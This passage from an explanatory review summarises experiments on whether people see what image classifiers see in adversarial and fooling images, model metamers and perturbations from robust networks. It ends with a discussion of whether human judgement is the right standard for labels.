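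For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many people had agreed with the machine more often than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people did. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure says little about how often people agreed. Chance in that experiment is one match in 48 images, so someone with two matches counts as agreeing with the machine. Even if every participant had been blindfolded, about 45% would have counted. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on half the images. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement from the original data:

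| Images | Choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Evolved static | 8 images to match with a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
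| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits, excluding the original | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in a corner | Machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | Machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

Across the experiments, people agreed with the machine's labels more often than chance would predict, which contradicts the description of these images as meaningless to people. But when people had 48 labels to choose from, they disagreed with the machine nine times out of ten. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance. A few images accounted for much of the remaining agreement, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that resembled a chainlink fence.

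Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial clues, such as colour, to rule out unlikely labels. They tested this in the first of five new online experiments, each with 200 people. Half the participants chose between the network's label for an image and three others that also suited it. The other half chose between the network's label and three random ones. For example, one of the ten images showed a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", and the similar alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% of the time when they were similar. Guessing would give 25%. The network had over 99% confidence in its label with all 1,000 classes available.

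Agreement also depended on the choice of image. For each of ten classes, the researchers used the fooling images that an earlier group had judged most and least like the class. When the alternative labels were random, people agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. People did no better than chance on static-like images made to fool an MNIST network.

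Zhou and Firestone also made new static images by gradient ascent from noise and asked people which of three images matched a label. Agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image. This differs from the 29% in the earlier test with evolved static, but they had noticed a small object was often visible near the centre of those earlier images.

The last experiment used 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People still agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance when the alternative labels also fitted the image. This was a difficult test, because the researchers chose the alternatives using labels that 20 other people had suggested for the images. But it shows that networks can agree on a label that people find less suitable than others.

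Both groups' results fit Nguyen and colleagues' view that fooling images contain some features of a class but no whole object. Zhou and Firestone similarly note that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier must choose a label, so its output can't capture this difference. Their experiments show that people can sometimes predict a network's label, but not that people see the images as the network does.

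Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in the altered panda image, even with only two labels to choose from. They attribute this to the limits of human eyesight and say that it reveals little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that these limits cannot be the main reason why people and classifiers differ on adversarial images in general. They note that the same algorithm produced some images that people could interpret and others that they could not, and that some attacks make obvious changes, such as altering an object's colour or pose.

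### Images that a network treats as equivalent

Another approach is to find images that produce nearly the same response in a network and test whether people see the same thing in them. Feather, Durango and colleagues did this in 2019 in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot distinguish, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a given photograph.

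The two-pixel score 2x₁ − x₂ has simple metamers. It is 0.5 for both the uniform grey image (0.5, 0.5) and the image (0.25, 0), which has a dark grey pixel next to a black one. A network that passed on only this score could not distinguish the two images, although a person easily could. A layer in a deep network may discard such differences because they do not affect the label, just as a good classifier ignores lighting. If people ignore the same differences, they should recognise the metamer as the original object.

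In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested this with about 20 people per experiment. They made each metamer by starting from noise and adjusting it until its activations in a chosen layer matched a photograph's, much as Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt images. The later layers then match too, so the network gives the metamer the photograph's label. Participants saw an image followed by a noise mask, then assigned the image to one of 16 categories.

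People recognised metamers made from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. For metamers from the last layers of ordinary networks, their accuracy was close to chance (about 6%). This happened with five standard ImageNet networks and five others trained on larger datasets. Training without labels did not solve the problem, and neither did training on images repainted in different styles, which makes a network rely less on texture.

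Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Ilyas and colleagues had seen by inspection that images rebuilt from a robust network look more like the originals, and these measurements support that. A total variation prior also made an ordinary network's metamers easier to recognise, but by less than adversarial training did. Metamers from the late layers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs.

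Robustness itself may not make metamers recognisable. Among 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but it came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally hard to fool, but people recognised one version's metamers much better than the other's.

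Other networks also failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of an ordinary network, and the metamers that were hardest for them tended to be hardest for people too. Much of the mismatch with people is therefore specific to each network. This is consistent with the transfer of adversarial examples, which is evidence that networks respond to some of the same patterns, because they could still differ in what they ignore.

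Feather and colleagues consider whether people might also have peculiarities of this kind, in which case the result would be weak evidence of a difference between people and networks. They cannot rule this out, because nobody can run the same search on a brain. They argue against it by pointing out that changes to a network's training or design reduced its peculiarities, so recognition does not require them. *MAME* describes a method of exploring metamers that uses feedback from people.

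The metamer experiments are strong evidence that ordinary networks do not perceive images as people do. An image that looks like noise to people can produce the same late-layer activations as a real photograph, and the network can classify it as a clear example of a class.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

Robust networks produce more readable pictures, so perturbations designed to fool them might also affect people more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) had another reason to expect this. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, they cite Guo and colleagues as finding that robust networks could predict small image changes to which recording sites in the primate visual system were unexpectedly sensitive.

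The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds with no mask afterwards, then chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The perturbations to the photographs came from four versions of a ResNet-50, one ordinary and three robust, and had an L2 size of up to 30, with pixel values on a 0–1 scale. Random noise of that size hardly affects people's answers.

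Perturbations of size 30 from an ordinary network had little effect. With perturbations of the same size from a network adversarially trained at size 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the researchers aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, had almost no effect. Untargeted perturbations gave similar results at display times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so haste is unlikely to explain their effect.

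A perturbation of size 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130, but it typically changes each pixel value by about 20 grey levels. That is over ten times the change in the ostrich images of Szegedy and colleagues. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second robust network. But a perturbation of about 9, or six grey levels, was enough to give people a 10% chance of choosing the target category.

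Gaziv and colleagues provide the best evidence for shared perception between people and networks, but it applies to robust networks and to image changes much larger than those that fool ordinary networks. Many of their images are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense, because people no longer see the original object in them.

### Whether people are the right standard

Goodfellow objects to using people as the standard because "human perception is not the definition of truth", and this objection underlies his wider definition of adversarial examples. He would like classifiers to be harder to fool than people. Elsayed and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, give the example that whether a number is prime does not depend on what people say, especially when they have little time to answer. They also point out that if an adversarial example had to make a network disagree with people, nobody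 could make one for a person.

In object recognition, however, people usually supply the labels. Elsayed and colleagues used the label of the unaltered photograph and assumed that their perturbations were too small to change the true class. They defended this assumption by noting that people given enough time generally still saw the original object. Tests of networks rely on the same assumption. Goodfellow wants them to allow the largest perturbation that leaves the original label correct.

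In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, random noise of size 30 didn't change the category people saw, but changes within that limit, made using a robust network, could make most people call a picture of a dog a bird. A researcher who relied on the noise result might treat 30 as a safe limit and keep the label "dog". The test would then count it as an error if another network classified the altered image as a bird. The altered image is no longer a photograph of a real animal, so there is little besides people's judgement to decide which label is right.

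Goodfellow's objection matters most when researchers are testing whether a classifier is correct. A network that uses the faint patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues may correctly label a photograph that people find ambiguous, so a difference from human vision is not always a defect. The objection is weaker when researchers are testing whether a network uses the same features as people, because they then need to measure people's responses.
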